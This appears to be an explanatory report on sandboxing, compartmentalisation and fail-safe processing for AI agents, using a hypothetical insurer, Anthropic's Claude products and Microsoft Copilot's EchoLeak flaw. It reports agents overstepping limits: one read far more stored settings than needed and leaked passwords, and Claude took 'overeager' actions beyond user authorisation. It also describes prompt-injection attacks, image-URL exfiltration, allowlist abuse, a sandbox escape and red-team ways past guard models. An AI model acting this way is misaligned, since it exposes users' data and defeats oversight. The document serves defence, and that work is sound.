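# Sandboxing, compartmentalisation and fail-safe processing for AI in company data flows

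## What can go wrong when AI joins a company's data flow, and the three safeguards

Sandboxing, compartmentalisation and fail-safe processing are ways to limit the damage an AI system can do inside a company. All three are older than modern AI. A sandbox confines a program to certain files, networks and other programs. Compartmentalisation keeps data, permissions and duties apart so that a failure in one place does not spread. Fail-safe processing means that when something breaks, work stops, waits or goes to a person. Companies began to need these safeguards for AI when language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, started to read company mail, query databases and trigger payments.

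The AI component of a data flow is the part in which a model reads, writes or decides. An agent is an AI system that acts through tools, for instance by running code or sending mail. The model only produces text, including requests known as tool calls, which ordinary software carries out. A company can therefore place a check between the request and the action, and that check need not depend on the model's judgement.

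### An insurer's claims flow

Insurers already run systems of this kind. Allianz's *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims Processing* describes Project Nemo, which the company launched in Australia in July 2025 to handle claims under 500 Australian dollars for food spoiled in a power cut. Seven agents share the work (one checks the cover, another checks the weather and another looks for fraud), and a claims professional makes every payout decision. But in many cases insurers' agents can trigger payments and customer notices themselves, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Now Running the Back Office at Insurance Giants*, a news report of February 2026.

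Imagine an insurer somewhere between the two. It has 500,000 customers, and its AI component reads claim e-mails, looks up customer records, drafts replies and proposes payments. A claim takes this route:

1. A customer e-mails a claim with photographs and an invoice. Data enters here, and anyone who knows the address can send it. The mail server stores a copy.
2. Ordinary software assembles one long text for the model: the insurer's standing instructions, a description of the available tools, and the e-mail with its attachments. If another company hosts the model, this text leaves the insurer's machines.
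3. The model writes a tool call for the customer's record. The software queries the database, where the records are stored, and adds the policy, address, bank account and earlier claims to the text.
4. The model reads the longer text and makes its next request. The loop runs until the claim is finished or the software reaches a set number of steps.
5. The component hands over a draft reply and a proposed payment. The reply leaves by mail; the money and the account details leave through the bank.
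6. A log stores the whole exchange.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) traces the loop in the middle in general-purpose agents and points out that sensitive data can sit in the intermediate messages even when the final answer shows none of it. At the insurer, a customer's bank details end up in the database, the model's working text and the log, so a company that guards only the database leaves two copies unprotected.

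### Three sources of harm

The model can make mistakes. It might read €120,00, the German format for 120 euros, as 12,000 euros. Or it might confuse two customers named Maria Keller and put the wrong address in a reply.

The component can also understand the task and still pursue it by means that nobody wanted. If the lookup of a customer number returns nothing, a clerk would probably ask a colleague, but the component might search the entire customer table for similar names, or open an archive with a password it found in a shared folder. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a real case in which a coding assistant could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, read far more of the machine's stored settings than it needed, and leaked live passwords. Better models will not necessarily prevent this. *How we contain Claude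 across products*, a May 2026 engineering account by Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, observes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are also better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

Outsiders can also manipulate the assistant through prompt injection, which is text in the material a model reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction. For example, a fraudster could send the insurer a claim with an instruction, hidden in white text on a white background, to attach other customers' files to the reply. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported that the security firm Barracuda had found phishing e-mails designed to manipulate both the human reader and the AI assistant.

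Anthropic also counts a company's own users as a source of risk, whether they are careless or malicious. An employee can tell the component directly to export the customer list, without using hidden text, though many of the same limits will stop him.

### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types part of a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers learned to prevent this with parameterised queries, which make the database engine treat the form's contents as a value and never as a command. A language model has no equivalent safeguard. It receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words,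 and David C writes that it only ever predicts the "next token". If a job applicant hides a sentence asking for approval in a CV, a recruiter's AI may approve the CV. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix this, and he advises companies to reduce both the likelihood and the impact of such attacks.

Developers label text by its source, such as a user's message or a tool's output, and train models to give tool output less authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined what happens to these labels inside the model. They wrapped identical passages in different labels and trained small classifiers to recognise the label from the model's internal activity. Because only the labels differed, the classifiers could learn only from them. On other text, the same classifiers responded to style, identifying a passage that sounded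 like a user's message as one even when it was labelled as tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

It is harder to say how often attacks work in practice. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a public competition they ran, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Some attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one scenario, which could have come from the insurer's mailroom, a user asks for urgent messages, and a fake marketing e-mail makes the assistant mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, which still looks normal to the user. Unlike most criminals, the contestants could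 read the conversation beforehand and knew which action they had to provoke. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks confined to a single turn.

A mailbox also lets attackers try as many times as they like. On another benchmark, Anthropic found that about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against its later model Claude Opus 4.7. After 100 attempts, each adapted to the earlier ones, the success rate was 5–6%.

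The insurer can hardly tell the model to ignore every instruction in an e-mail, since a claim e-mail consists of requests. "Please pay this into my new account" is fine from the customer and fraud from anyone else. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that agents often have to follow instructions they find while working, such as a tool's documentation. They distinguish useful instructions from harmful ones by where the text came from and how far it changes the task. They also doubt that one model can guard another, because a guard that correctly refuses 99% of the time leaves 1% for attackers to find.

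*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a 2026 position paper, argues that a company should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce its limits outside it, so that they hold whether the model is manipulated, makes an error or pursues a misaligned objective. The paper concedes that training models to resist attack can help substantially, and that outside controls take engineering effort and make the model somewhat less useful. The disagreement is over whether a trained model can be the only barrier. The competition results indicate that it cannot, at least where strangers supply the text.

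### What each safeguard limits and what it leaves

A sandbox is an execution environment that limits which files, networks and programs the code inside can reach. (A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial scheme run by a public authority, and doesn't by itself create a technical barrier.) The insurer could open attachments and run the component's code in a sandbox with egress control, which restricts where data can be sent. This usually relies on an allowlist, which names the permitted destinations and blocks all others. Code hidden in an invoice then cannot send files to a stranger's server. If the payment system's password never enters the sandbox, an overzealous model cannot leak it either. As Anthropic notes, this protection holds regardless of what causes the attempted leak.

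The sandbox does not prevent harm that passes through a channel it permits. The insurer has to send replies to claimants, and a reply can contain the wrong Maria Keller's address. This kind of access control determines whether an agent may have a piece of information but does not control where the information goes next, so some researchers want to attach labels to data and track them through the system. Confidential computing addresses a different problem. It protects data from the machine's operator by keeping it encrypted in memory while a processor works on it.

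A compartment is a set of data, permissions or duties kept apart so that a failure in one does not spread to another. One rule for drawing the boundaries, passed on by David C, is that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. A component reading a claimant's e-mail would then get only that claimant's record. If a hidden line in the e-mail asks for other people's files, the request fails because the component cannot reach them. Ordinary software has to pick the record, and it should send replies to the address on file, since a fraudster can forge a sender's name.

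Duties can also be divided, so that the component that reads e-mail has no permission to make payments. Splitting the work among several agents, as Allianz does, helps with containment only if each agent has its own narrow permissions and does not pass raw text to the next. Many products lack even the basic division. All four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested fed trusted and untrusted data into one shared context. Failures can still occur within a compartment. For example, the component can misread the claimant's own invoice, or a dishonest customer can manipulate his own claim.

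In a fail-safe design, a fault leads to a state that does little harm, such as stopping, holding an item or handing it to a person. At the insurer, a payment above €1,000 might wait for a claims handler, and a deleted record might stay recoverable for a month. Restoring that record would be a rollback, the return of a system or its data to an earlier known-good state. Fail-safe processing works best against errors that a person or system notices, and a plausible but wrong payment of €300 triggers no alert. Leaks are worse, because a rollback cannot undo the disclosure of a medical report to a stranger.

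Designers also have to decide what happens when a check itself cannot run. Say the insurer's fraud-screening service crashes on the night after a storm:

- A fail-closed system refuses the action, so no payment goes out until the service returns. Honest customers wait, and an attacker who can crash the service can stop all payments.
- A fail-open system lets the action through. Customers get their money on time, but crashing the check has become a way past it.
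- A fallback moves the work to an older process, here the claims handlers' manual queue. This works only while the insurer still employs enough people who know how to run it.

Few companies will want every AI tool to fail the same way. Failing open is tolerable for a tool that sorts mail by topic but reckless for one that makes payments. A shop's emergency exit reflects the same choice. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* observes that outsiders cannot come in through it, but insiders can get out in an emergency.

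### The principles of 1975

Most of this reasoning predates language models by half a century. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, published in 1975 by the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder, sets out eight design principles for systems with many users, four of which apply directly to the insurer.

*Fail-safe defaults* means that a system grants access only where a rule permits it, so it refuses any case that people forgot to write a rule for. People soon notice and complain about a wrong refusal, but a wrong permission can go unseen for years. The term is narrower than "fail-safe" in general, which also covers holding and undoing work.

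*Least privilege* gives every program and every user only the access the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder compared it to the military's need-to-know rule and valued it chiefly because it limits the damage from an accident or error.

*Separation of privilege* requires two keys, as with a bank's safe-deposit box, so that no single accident or deception is enough. The insurer follows this principle when the component proposes a payment and a handler approves it. The handler has to look at the invoice, because if they read only the component's summary, a single manipulated text can mislead both of them.

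*Complete mediation* means checking every access to every object, and it depends on a foolproof way of identifying the source of each request. AI components strain this principle most, because a database query arrives under the component's account whether the insurer's instructions or a fraudster's e-mail prompted it. Security engineers call a privileged program a confused deputy when it misuses its authority on behalf of someone with less, and David C regards this flaw as impossible to fix in language models.

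The old principles are also harder to apply to general-purpose agents. Christodorescu and colleagues note that a phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions in advance, while a general-purpose agent is given its job only when a user types a request. This is less of a worry for the insurer, because claims handling is narrow enough for someone to write the rules beforehand. That is a reason to prefer a narrow component to a general assistant with access to everything.

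### Likelihood times damage

The blast radius of a component is the most damage it could do with the access it has. A simple estimate of risk is the likelihood of a failure multiplied by the blast radius. In Anthropic's experience, safeguards and training have steadily lowered the likelihood, while the blast radius has grown as its agents have become more capable and gained more access.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two factors differ. Suppose the insurer's component has a 2% chance per year of a serious failure, which would expose every record the component can reach.

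| Invented case | Chance per year | Records in reach | Expected records exposed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 500,000 | 10,000 |
| Failure rate halved | 1% | 500,000 | 5,000 |
| Access cut to the current batch of claims | 2% | 50 | 1 |

Halving the failure rate might take a better model and months of testing, and the worst case would still be the loss of all 500,000 records. Cutting access lowers the worst case to 50 records and the expected loss by a factor of 10,000. To get the same expected loss from reliability alone, the insurer would need a component that fails once in 500,000 years, a rate nobody could verify by testing.

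The comparison makes the access limit look slightly more effective than it is. An attacker who gets an e-mail into a thousand batches could reach 50,000 records, so the insurer also needs a cap on lookups over time and someone to watch for repeated attempts. The limit also makes it harder to notice that ten customers have sent in the same invoice, because a system has to look across all of them to see this. The insurer could leave that search to a separate program that returns only a yes or no.

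Payments need a separate calculation that uses euros instead of records and a daily ceiling instead of the batch. The insurer can do these calculations before launch, which is when a system moves from trial to regular company use or to paying customers. Until then, the insurer can run the component on test copies, away from production (the live systems and data the business runs on). It can then release the component in stages, keeping the blast radius small while it can still only guess the failure rate.

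## Sandboxing an AI agent: how Anthropic confines Claude in three products

The insurer's claims component is hypothetical, but Anthropic has had to solve the same problem in products with real users. In its May 2026 account, Anthropic explains how it limits the damage that three of them could do. The chat assistant claude.ai can write and run code on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code is a programming agent that works on a developer's own computer, and Claude Cowork does general office work on the files in a folder the user chooses.

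A company can limit such an agent by having a person approve each action, or by confining it to an environment where most harmful actions are impossible. Claude Code launched with approvals, but within weeks users were paying less and less attention to them. Anthropic has since put most of its effort into confinement.

### How a computer confines a program

To open a file or a network connection, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Sandboxes restrict what a program can get from the kernel. They differ mainly in how much of the kernel the program can still reach, and a flaw in any reachable part might let the program escape the sandbox.

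The lightest sandboxes restrict an ordinary process. On Linux, namespaces give a process its own view of the files, the other running programs and the network, so a process whose network namespace has no connection cannot go online. System-call filters reject requests to the kernel that the program doesn't need to make. Docker, a widely used container tool, blocks about 44 system calls by default. Bubblewrap, a small Linux tool, sets up such restrictions around a program, as does Seatbelt, a framework built into macOS. A container combines namespaces and filters with a packaged set of files. These methods add little delay, but the confined program still shares the machine's kernel, and Anthropic's company guide *Securely deploying AI agents* warns that a kernel flaw could let code escape.

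gVisor puts a second kernel in between. It runs in user space, meaning as an ordinary program without the real kernel's powers, and answers most system calls itself. Malicious code would have to break gVisor first, and even then it would have only limited access to the real kernel. The cost depends on the work. A long calculation runs at nearly full speed, simple system calls take about twice as long, and a program that constantly opens and closes files can run 10 to 200 times slower.

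A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. Software called a hypervisor runs it, and processor features keep it separate from the host, the real machine underneath. Code that takes over the inner kernel still has to get through the hypervisor to reach the host. Booting a whole operating system takes time and memory, although Firecracker, a stripped-down design, starts in under 125 milliseconds. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* calls a dedicated virtual machine the strongest separation. But the company's guide rates gVisor and virtual machines equally, as "excellent" with a correct setup, because a virtual machine is only as safe as its hypervisor and simulated devices.

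### Three sandboxes for three kinds of user

| | claude.ai | Claude Code with its sandbox on | Cowork on the user's computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | Bubblewrap or Seatbelt | Virtual machine |
| Code can read | Files in the session | By default, almost the whole computer | Folders the user connects |
| Code can write | Files in the session, which then disappear | The project folder and a temporary folder | Connected folders, unless they are read-only |
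| Code can contact | Whatever the customer's network setting permits | Approved hosts, through a proxy | Approved hosts, through a proxy |
| User's credentials | On the user's computer, out of reach | Readable unless someone protects them | In the computer's keychain, outside the virtual machine |
| Start-up | Start of a container | Almost no delay | Full boot of a virtual machine |
| What the user has to judge | Nothing | Shell commands | Nothing |
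| What the company's security staff can watch | Nothing runs on company machines | Ordinary processes | One opaque process |

Anthropic runs code for many claude.ai users on shared machines, so it mainly has to protect its own servers and keep users from harming one another. A container that is deleted after the session suits this purpose. Claude cannot delete a user's documents, because the container does not hold them, but it also cannot keep a lasting workspace for the user. Most of Anthropic's security work before launch was on conventional matters such as network configuration and how internal services identify themselves to each other. The insurer's sandbox for attachments could also use a temporary container, since reading an invoice requires no lasting access to anything.

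A programming agent needs the developer's files, tools and network. At launch, Claude Code could read freely but had to ask before writing a file, going online or running a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Anthropic considered this workable because developers can read such commands and judge the risk. It added the sandbox later so that Claude Code would ask less often. Commands inside the sandbox can't reach the network directly. They connect through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox, which checks each host's name against an allowlist that starts out empty.

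The protection has large gaps by default. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the sandbox is off until someone turns it on, and covers only shell commands. Claude's tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules, and connectors that run on the same computer have the user's full access. Sandboxed commands can also read stored passwords and keys, because no built-in list protects them. A developer can block access to the files that hold them, or mask a key. With masking, the command receives a placeholder, and the proxy inserts the real key in requests to approved hosts.

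By default, Claude Code fails open: if a required part of the sandbox is missing, it runs commands without the sandbox. Claude can also retry a failed command outside the sandbox, usually subject to approval. A company can change both settings centrally, so that Claude Code does not start without a sandbox and Claude cannot retry commands outside it. The company should probably do this before its first developer starts using Claude Code. For unattended work, Anthropic advises running the whole program in a container, a virtual machine or a broader version of the sandbox.

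Cowork's users are office workers, and most of them cannot tell whether a line of shell code is harmless. If asked, they would approve commands without being able to judge them, so Anthropic chose a boundary that users don't need to understand. The virtual machine can access only the folders that the user shares, and Cowork can make a folder read-only or allow editing but not deletion. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine, which instead receives a token, a temporary digital pass with reduced rights. The token can expire or be revoked without affecting the user's own login.

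In the first version of Cowork, the entire agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no program outside could grant an exception. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working. Anthropic therefore moved the agent's main loop outside and left only code execution inside. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal, but the hypervisor now confines less of the agent. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, Claude's own file tools run directly on the computer, where permission checks in the application limit them.

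Since the May account, Anthropic has moved Cowork sessions to its own servers by default. Each session there runs in a temporary sandbox, and all its traffic passes through a proxy that the sandbox cannot reconfigure. The only credentials inside the sandbox are tokens that expire within hours, while the authorisations for connected services stay outside. However, any file that Claude opens passes through Anthropic's servers. These cloud sessions are on by default for Team customers, but off for Enterprise customers until an owner turns them on.

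Some companies will want the code to run on their own machines. VentureBeat reports that Claude Managed Agents, another Anthropic service, allows this by running the agent's loop at Anthropic and its tools on the company's systems. In most deployments, by contrast, credentials pass through the agent itself, so a manipulated agent can use them to do damage.

### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve hundreds of requests stop reading them. In Anthropic's usage data, Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so these rates alone do not prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they read when a question is worth their time. Experienced users auto-approve about twice as often as new ones, but they also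 interrupt the agent more often when it goes off track.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so developers may be more careful with real code. Even so, the decline over a session is a serious problem for agents that work for hours.

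The sandbox makes many permission prompts unnecessary, because a command confined to the project folder does little harm. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports 84% fewer prompts in the company's internal use. This figure does not directly measure how much harm the sandbox prevented.

Auto mode hands the approval to a classifier, here a second language model that allows or blocks an action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the procedure:

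1. Actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. So do edits inside the project, which the developer can review and reverse.
2. For other actions, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might talk it into a bad decision, or the web pages and files the agent has read, which might contain hidden instructions.
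3. A quick yes-or-no check comes first and tends to block too much. If it objects, the classifier examines the action again and reasons at length.
4. After a refusal, Claude looks for a safer way. Three refusals in a row, or twenty in one session, bring in a person.

In Anthropic's tests, this procedure stopped about 83% of overeager actions, in which Claude goes beyond what the user authorised in order to finish a task. The sample was 52 real cases from the company's own staff, of which roughly nine got through. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%. Among 10,000 ordinary tool calls by employees, the classifier wrongly blocked about 0.4%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks Claude to tidy up a proposed code change has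 not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

Results vary widely with the type of case. In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the plainly dangerous commands. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an experiment with deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions (81%) that exceeded the user's instructions. A company that gives its agents vague instructions should expect results closer to the second.

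Anthropic also looked at sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Another model graded the sessions. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves. For everyday programming, the realistic alternative to auto mode is often no review, since 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off.

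### What failed, and the repairs

Cowork's allowlist has to include Anthropic's own programming interface, because the product cannot work without it. That interface also accepts file uploads from every other customer. An outside report showed that hidden instructions in a workspace file could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's account. The proxy saw an approved destination and let the traffic through. (Willison (2026), a software developer who had covered the flaw earlier, nevertheless called Anthropic's account "fantastic".)

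Anthropic concluded that allowlisting an address permits every function available there. It added a proxy inside the virtual machine that passes requests to the interface only if they carry the session's token, so an upload to someone else's account fails. The check has to happen there because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. The insurer would face the same problem if it approved a file-sharing service for one supplier, since a fraudster can open an account at the same address.

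An allowlist can also cover less than its owner thinks. Claude Code's proxy checks the hostname but does not inspect encrypted traffic by default, and Anthropic warns that approving a broad domain such as github.com can let data out. In Cowork, the network rules do not apply to web search, web fetching or connectors, which have separate settings. Data can therefore still leave through these features if an administrator fills in only the allowlist.

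When a developer opens a project that someone else wrote, Claude Code asks whether they trust the folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of code that ran before the developer had answered. In the most direct case, Claude Code read the project's settings at start-up, and those settings could contain commands that run automatically. Claude Code now waits for the developer's consent before it reads or runs such material. Later in the session, the sandbox prevents commands from changing the files that Claude Code loads its settings from, because an agent could otherwise widen its own access for the next session.

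In each of these cases, the fault was in software that Anthropic had written. The hypervisors, system-call filters and gVisor, which attackers have been testing for much longer, did not fail. Anthropic advises others to use established parts and to be most suspicious of their own additions. It focused its review of claude.ai on the newer parts and published the code of Claude Code's sandbox so that outsiders can check it.

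An incident in July 2026 complicates this lesson. According to the OECD's *Claude Cowork AI Escapes Sandbox, Exposes Sensitive Mac Files* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, researchers at Accomplish AI found a way to escape Cowork's virtual machine on Macs and reach keys and cloud credentials on the host. The flaw exposed around 500,000 users before Anthropic addressed it. Whichever part was at fault, a company that buys an agent should ask for tests of the assembled product, because using well-known components does not rule out an escape.

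The virtual machine also kept out customers' own security software. Many large companies use endpoint detection and response software, which monitors the programs on each computer for signs of an attack, but it could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic first let administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, and conceded that this is not the same as live monitoring. It now also offers a real-time stream of events, which records whether a person approved each tool action, and a beta feature that lets administrators run their monitoring software inside the virtual machine. That software still cannot run in cloud sessions, so customers who depend on it have a reason to keep Cowork on their own computers.

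### What held against NVIDIA's red team

A red team attacks systems on their owner's behalf to find weaknesses. In *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* (July 2026), NVIDIA's red team describes six months of work on AI agents, most of them connected to a chat service. When an attack succeeded, it was usually because too many people could talk to the agent, its tools could run arbitrary code, nothing limited its outgoing connections, or it had access to passwords and keys in plain text.

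The team's top recommendation is to control who may use the agent. It found agents that held one employee's credentials but answered anyone on the internal network. Agents that ignored unauthorised people were much harder to attack. Anthropic says little about this in its account, probably because each of its products acts for the person who is logged in. Such control would matter at the insurer if staff could reach the claims component through the staff chat, where a trainee could otherwise use the access of the head of claims.

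Egress controls made attacks slower and less reliable. The attackers had no direct connection to the agent's environment, so they had to work through the conversation and start again when the agent began to refuse. They still obtained credentials, because an agent that could read a key would eventually repeat it in the chat. An allowlist therefore does not protect a secret if the agent can read it and strangers can message the agent. NVIDIA recommends keeping secrets in a separate store and giving the agent a narrow, short-lived token for each task, much as Cowork does. By that standard, Claude Code's default of letting commands read credential files is weak.

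NVIDIA advises avoiding shell commands wherever possible and, where an agent needs a shell, running it in an isolated environment with strict egress controls. Claude Code, however, depends on shell commands. Its team found that lists of permitted commands offer limited protection in programming work, because installing a package or running a test can execute any code the package or test contains. The insurer can avoid the problem because its claims handling doesn't require a shell.

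Both companies sell AI products, and NVIDIA names its own sandbox among the options, but academic work supports their emphasis on the environment. Pirch and colleagues tested four agents, including NVIDIA's NemoClaw, and found that several protections failed even against attackers with modest abilities. All four agents enforced file access at the same privilege level they used to process incoming text. The researchers concluded that established operating-system techniques could mitigate many of the flaws, though secure operation required detailed knowledge and careful configuration. They left out coding agents such as Claude Code, whose environments they consider more tightly controlled.

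### Why both teams put model-level defences second

Model-level defences include training, standing instructions and classifiers that inspect text or actions. There is a strong case for them because some harmful actions can be recognised only with some understanding of the task. A sandbox cannot distinguish a good edit from a ruinous one in a folder the agent is supposed to edit, or a justified payment from an unjustified one at the insurer.

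They can also perform very well. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 scenarios with hidden instructions, ten times each, on several models. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Even without auto mode, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. The attacks originally targeted an older Claude model. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, had more success when it looked for gaps in the classifier. The classifier missed 12% of Apollo's attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

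An internal exercise in February 2026 exposed a different limit. A researcher at Anthropic sent an employee what looked like an ordinary request from a colleague, with instructions to paste into Claude Code, and the employee ran them. One step sent stored cloud credentials to an outside address. In 25 runs of the same instructions, Claude sent the data 24 times. The runs tested only one set of instructions, after a person had already been deceived, so they don't show how often such attacks succeed in general. Because the instructions came from Claude's own user, a classifier had nothing unusual to detect, and Anthropic believes a human contractor would have done the same. Only blocking the connection or making the credentials file unreadable to Claude would have stopped the transfer.

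NVIDIA's team reached the same order of priorities by working as attackers. The protection it met most often was a standing instruction to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes with a second model as judge. The team repeatedly got past both, for instance by posing as administrators or by working up to a forbidden request in small steps. It still recommends recent models, which are harder to manipulate, but places them last in a list of controls that begins with controlling access to the agent and hardening the sandbox.

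Anthropic advises companies to design the confinement first and the model's behaviour second, but its own defaults do not quite follow this order. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans have used auto mode by default, while the sandbox remains off. A practical reason is that, as Anthropic explains, each new capability needs configuring before it works in a sandbox, and developers would probably switch off a sandbox that kept breaking their tools. That may be an acceptable compromise for a developer whose edits are easy to reverse. But a component that reads strangers' mail and can look up customer records should run inside a sandbox from the start, with the classifier as an additional check.

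## Separating data by permission: Microsoft 365 Copilot and the EchoLeak flaw

A sandbox can keep a programming agent away from most of a company's files, but an office assistant is useful because it can search them. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft programs, therefore relies on a compartment. When an employee asks a question, Copilot can use only material that the employee has permission to open. Two problems arose even though this permission check did not fail. In 2025 researchers disclosed a way to steal data through Copilot with a single e-mail, and in early 2026 Copilot summarised e-mails that companies had set it to exclude.

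### How Copilot finds company data

A question to Copilot takes this route:

1. Before anyone asks anything, software indexes the company's mail, chats and documents. *How Microsoft 365 Copilot Works* lists a semantic index among the product's parts. Such an index arranges text by meaning, so a search for "water damage" can also find a report about a burst pipe.
2. An employee types a question. A program called the orchestrator works out what information the model needs.
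3. The orchestrator searches through Microsoft Graph, the interface that connects Microsoft's office services. It gets back only items that the employee has permission to open.
4. The orchestrator adds the passages it found to the question. Together they form the model's context, which is the text the model works from. Microsoft calls this step grounding.
5. The model writes an answer. The program displays it, usually with links to the sources, and stores the exchange in the employee's chat history.

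The third step is a solid barrier because ordinary software enforces it before any data reaches the model. A trainee at the insurer cannot get Copilot to reveal the personnel files, because those files never enter its context. Microsoft stresses that Copilot always works within the signed-in user's permissions and has no view of the whole company.

But those permissions are set for each person, not for each task. If the insurer's head of claims asks for a summary of Maria Keller's claim, the task requires perhaps ten documents. The head of claims also has access to staff appraisals, the reinsurance contracts and the board papers, as well as any files that colleagues have shared too widely by mistake. A company can correct that oversharing before it adopts an assistant. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, calls the lack of guardrails at Copilot's launch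 "staggering".

Permissions also control who may read an item, regardless of who wrote it. Anyone can send the head of claims an e-mail. She has permission to open whatever is in her mailbox, so Copilot can retrieve the e-mail and place it in the same context as the board papers. David C's rule would lower the model's privileges to the sender's whenever it reads the sender's text. The attack depended on Copilot keeping the reader's privileges.

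### EchoLeak, barrier by barrier

Aim Security, a start-up, spent about three months working out how Copilot works internally. In January 2025 the company found a chain of weaknesses, which it named EchoLeak and reported to Microsoft. The public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, described it as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, meaning the victim does not have to click on anything.

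The attacker needed no account at the victim's company, only an employee's e-mail address. The e-mail contained no malware, just text with instructions for Copilot. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstructed the attack from published material. Microsoft had put several barriers in its path:

| What happened | What should have stopped it | Why it did not |
|---|---|---|
| The outside e-mail reached Copilot's context | A classifier that looks for prompt injection | The text read like an ordinary business request to a person |
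| The model read the e-mail together with internal material | Nothing apart from the model's own judgement | The employee had permission to open both |
| The model put internal data into a web address in its answer | A filter that removes outside links | The filter recognised one way of writing a link and missed another |
| The program tried to load an image from that address | A browser rule that permits images only from approved sites | An approved Microsoft service fetched the outside address on the program's behalf |
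| The employee read the answer | A mention of the e-mail as a source | The e-mail told the model not to mention it |

The fourth row shows why no click was necessary. To display an image from the web, a program has to request it from a server, and it does so as soon as the answer appears on the screen. The request contains the image's full address, so if that address includes a sentence from a confidential file, the server's owner receives the sentence even if no image comes back. The employee would have noticed a broken image at most.

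She did have to use Copilot, however. As Reddy and Gujral describe it, the hidden instructions took effect when she asked a question and the search retrieved the attacker's e-mail. The attacker could not choose when this happened, and could obtain only material that was in the context alongside the e-mail. This limits what a single answer can leak, but people who use the assistant all day get many answers, and more than one could leak data.

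Leaks through images were already well known. In *Trust No AI*, Rehberger (2024) lists eleven products in which he had found and reported the problem, including Bing Chat, ChatGPT and Claude, and advises developers not to display links or images from untrusted sites. He also describes an earlier flaw in Copilot itself, which researchers reported in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. As with EchoLeak, an e-mail made Copilot collect private data and put it in a link, but the user had to click the link to send the data.

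Microsoft had therefore prepared for this kind of leak, and its rule on approved sites blocked direct requests to the attacker's server. The rule failed because one approved service would fetch any address it received. Cowork's allowlist had a similar gap. A company reviewing an allowlist should check whether each entry can pass data to an outsider.

Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that Microsoft had tried to block the attack at several points. He considers the second row the basic flaw, because agents process trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process". The other barriers all had to detect something suspicious, such as a phrase, a link or a destination, so an attacker could look for a version they missed. A barrier in the second row would only have to identify the e-mail as coming from outside, not as an attack.

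### Severity and repair

Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Both scores are for an attack that is easy to carry out over the internet and needs no login or action by the user. Microsoft's score is higher because it also counted a small risk that the attacker alters data, and counted the damage as spreading beyond the faulty component into other systems. The US database counted the damage as contained. Microsoft's score is more useful for a company that relies on compartments, since a flaw in the assistant exposed mail and files that other services store.

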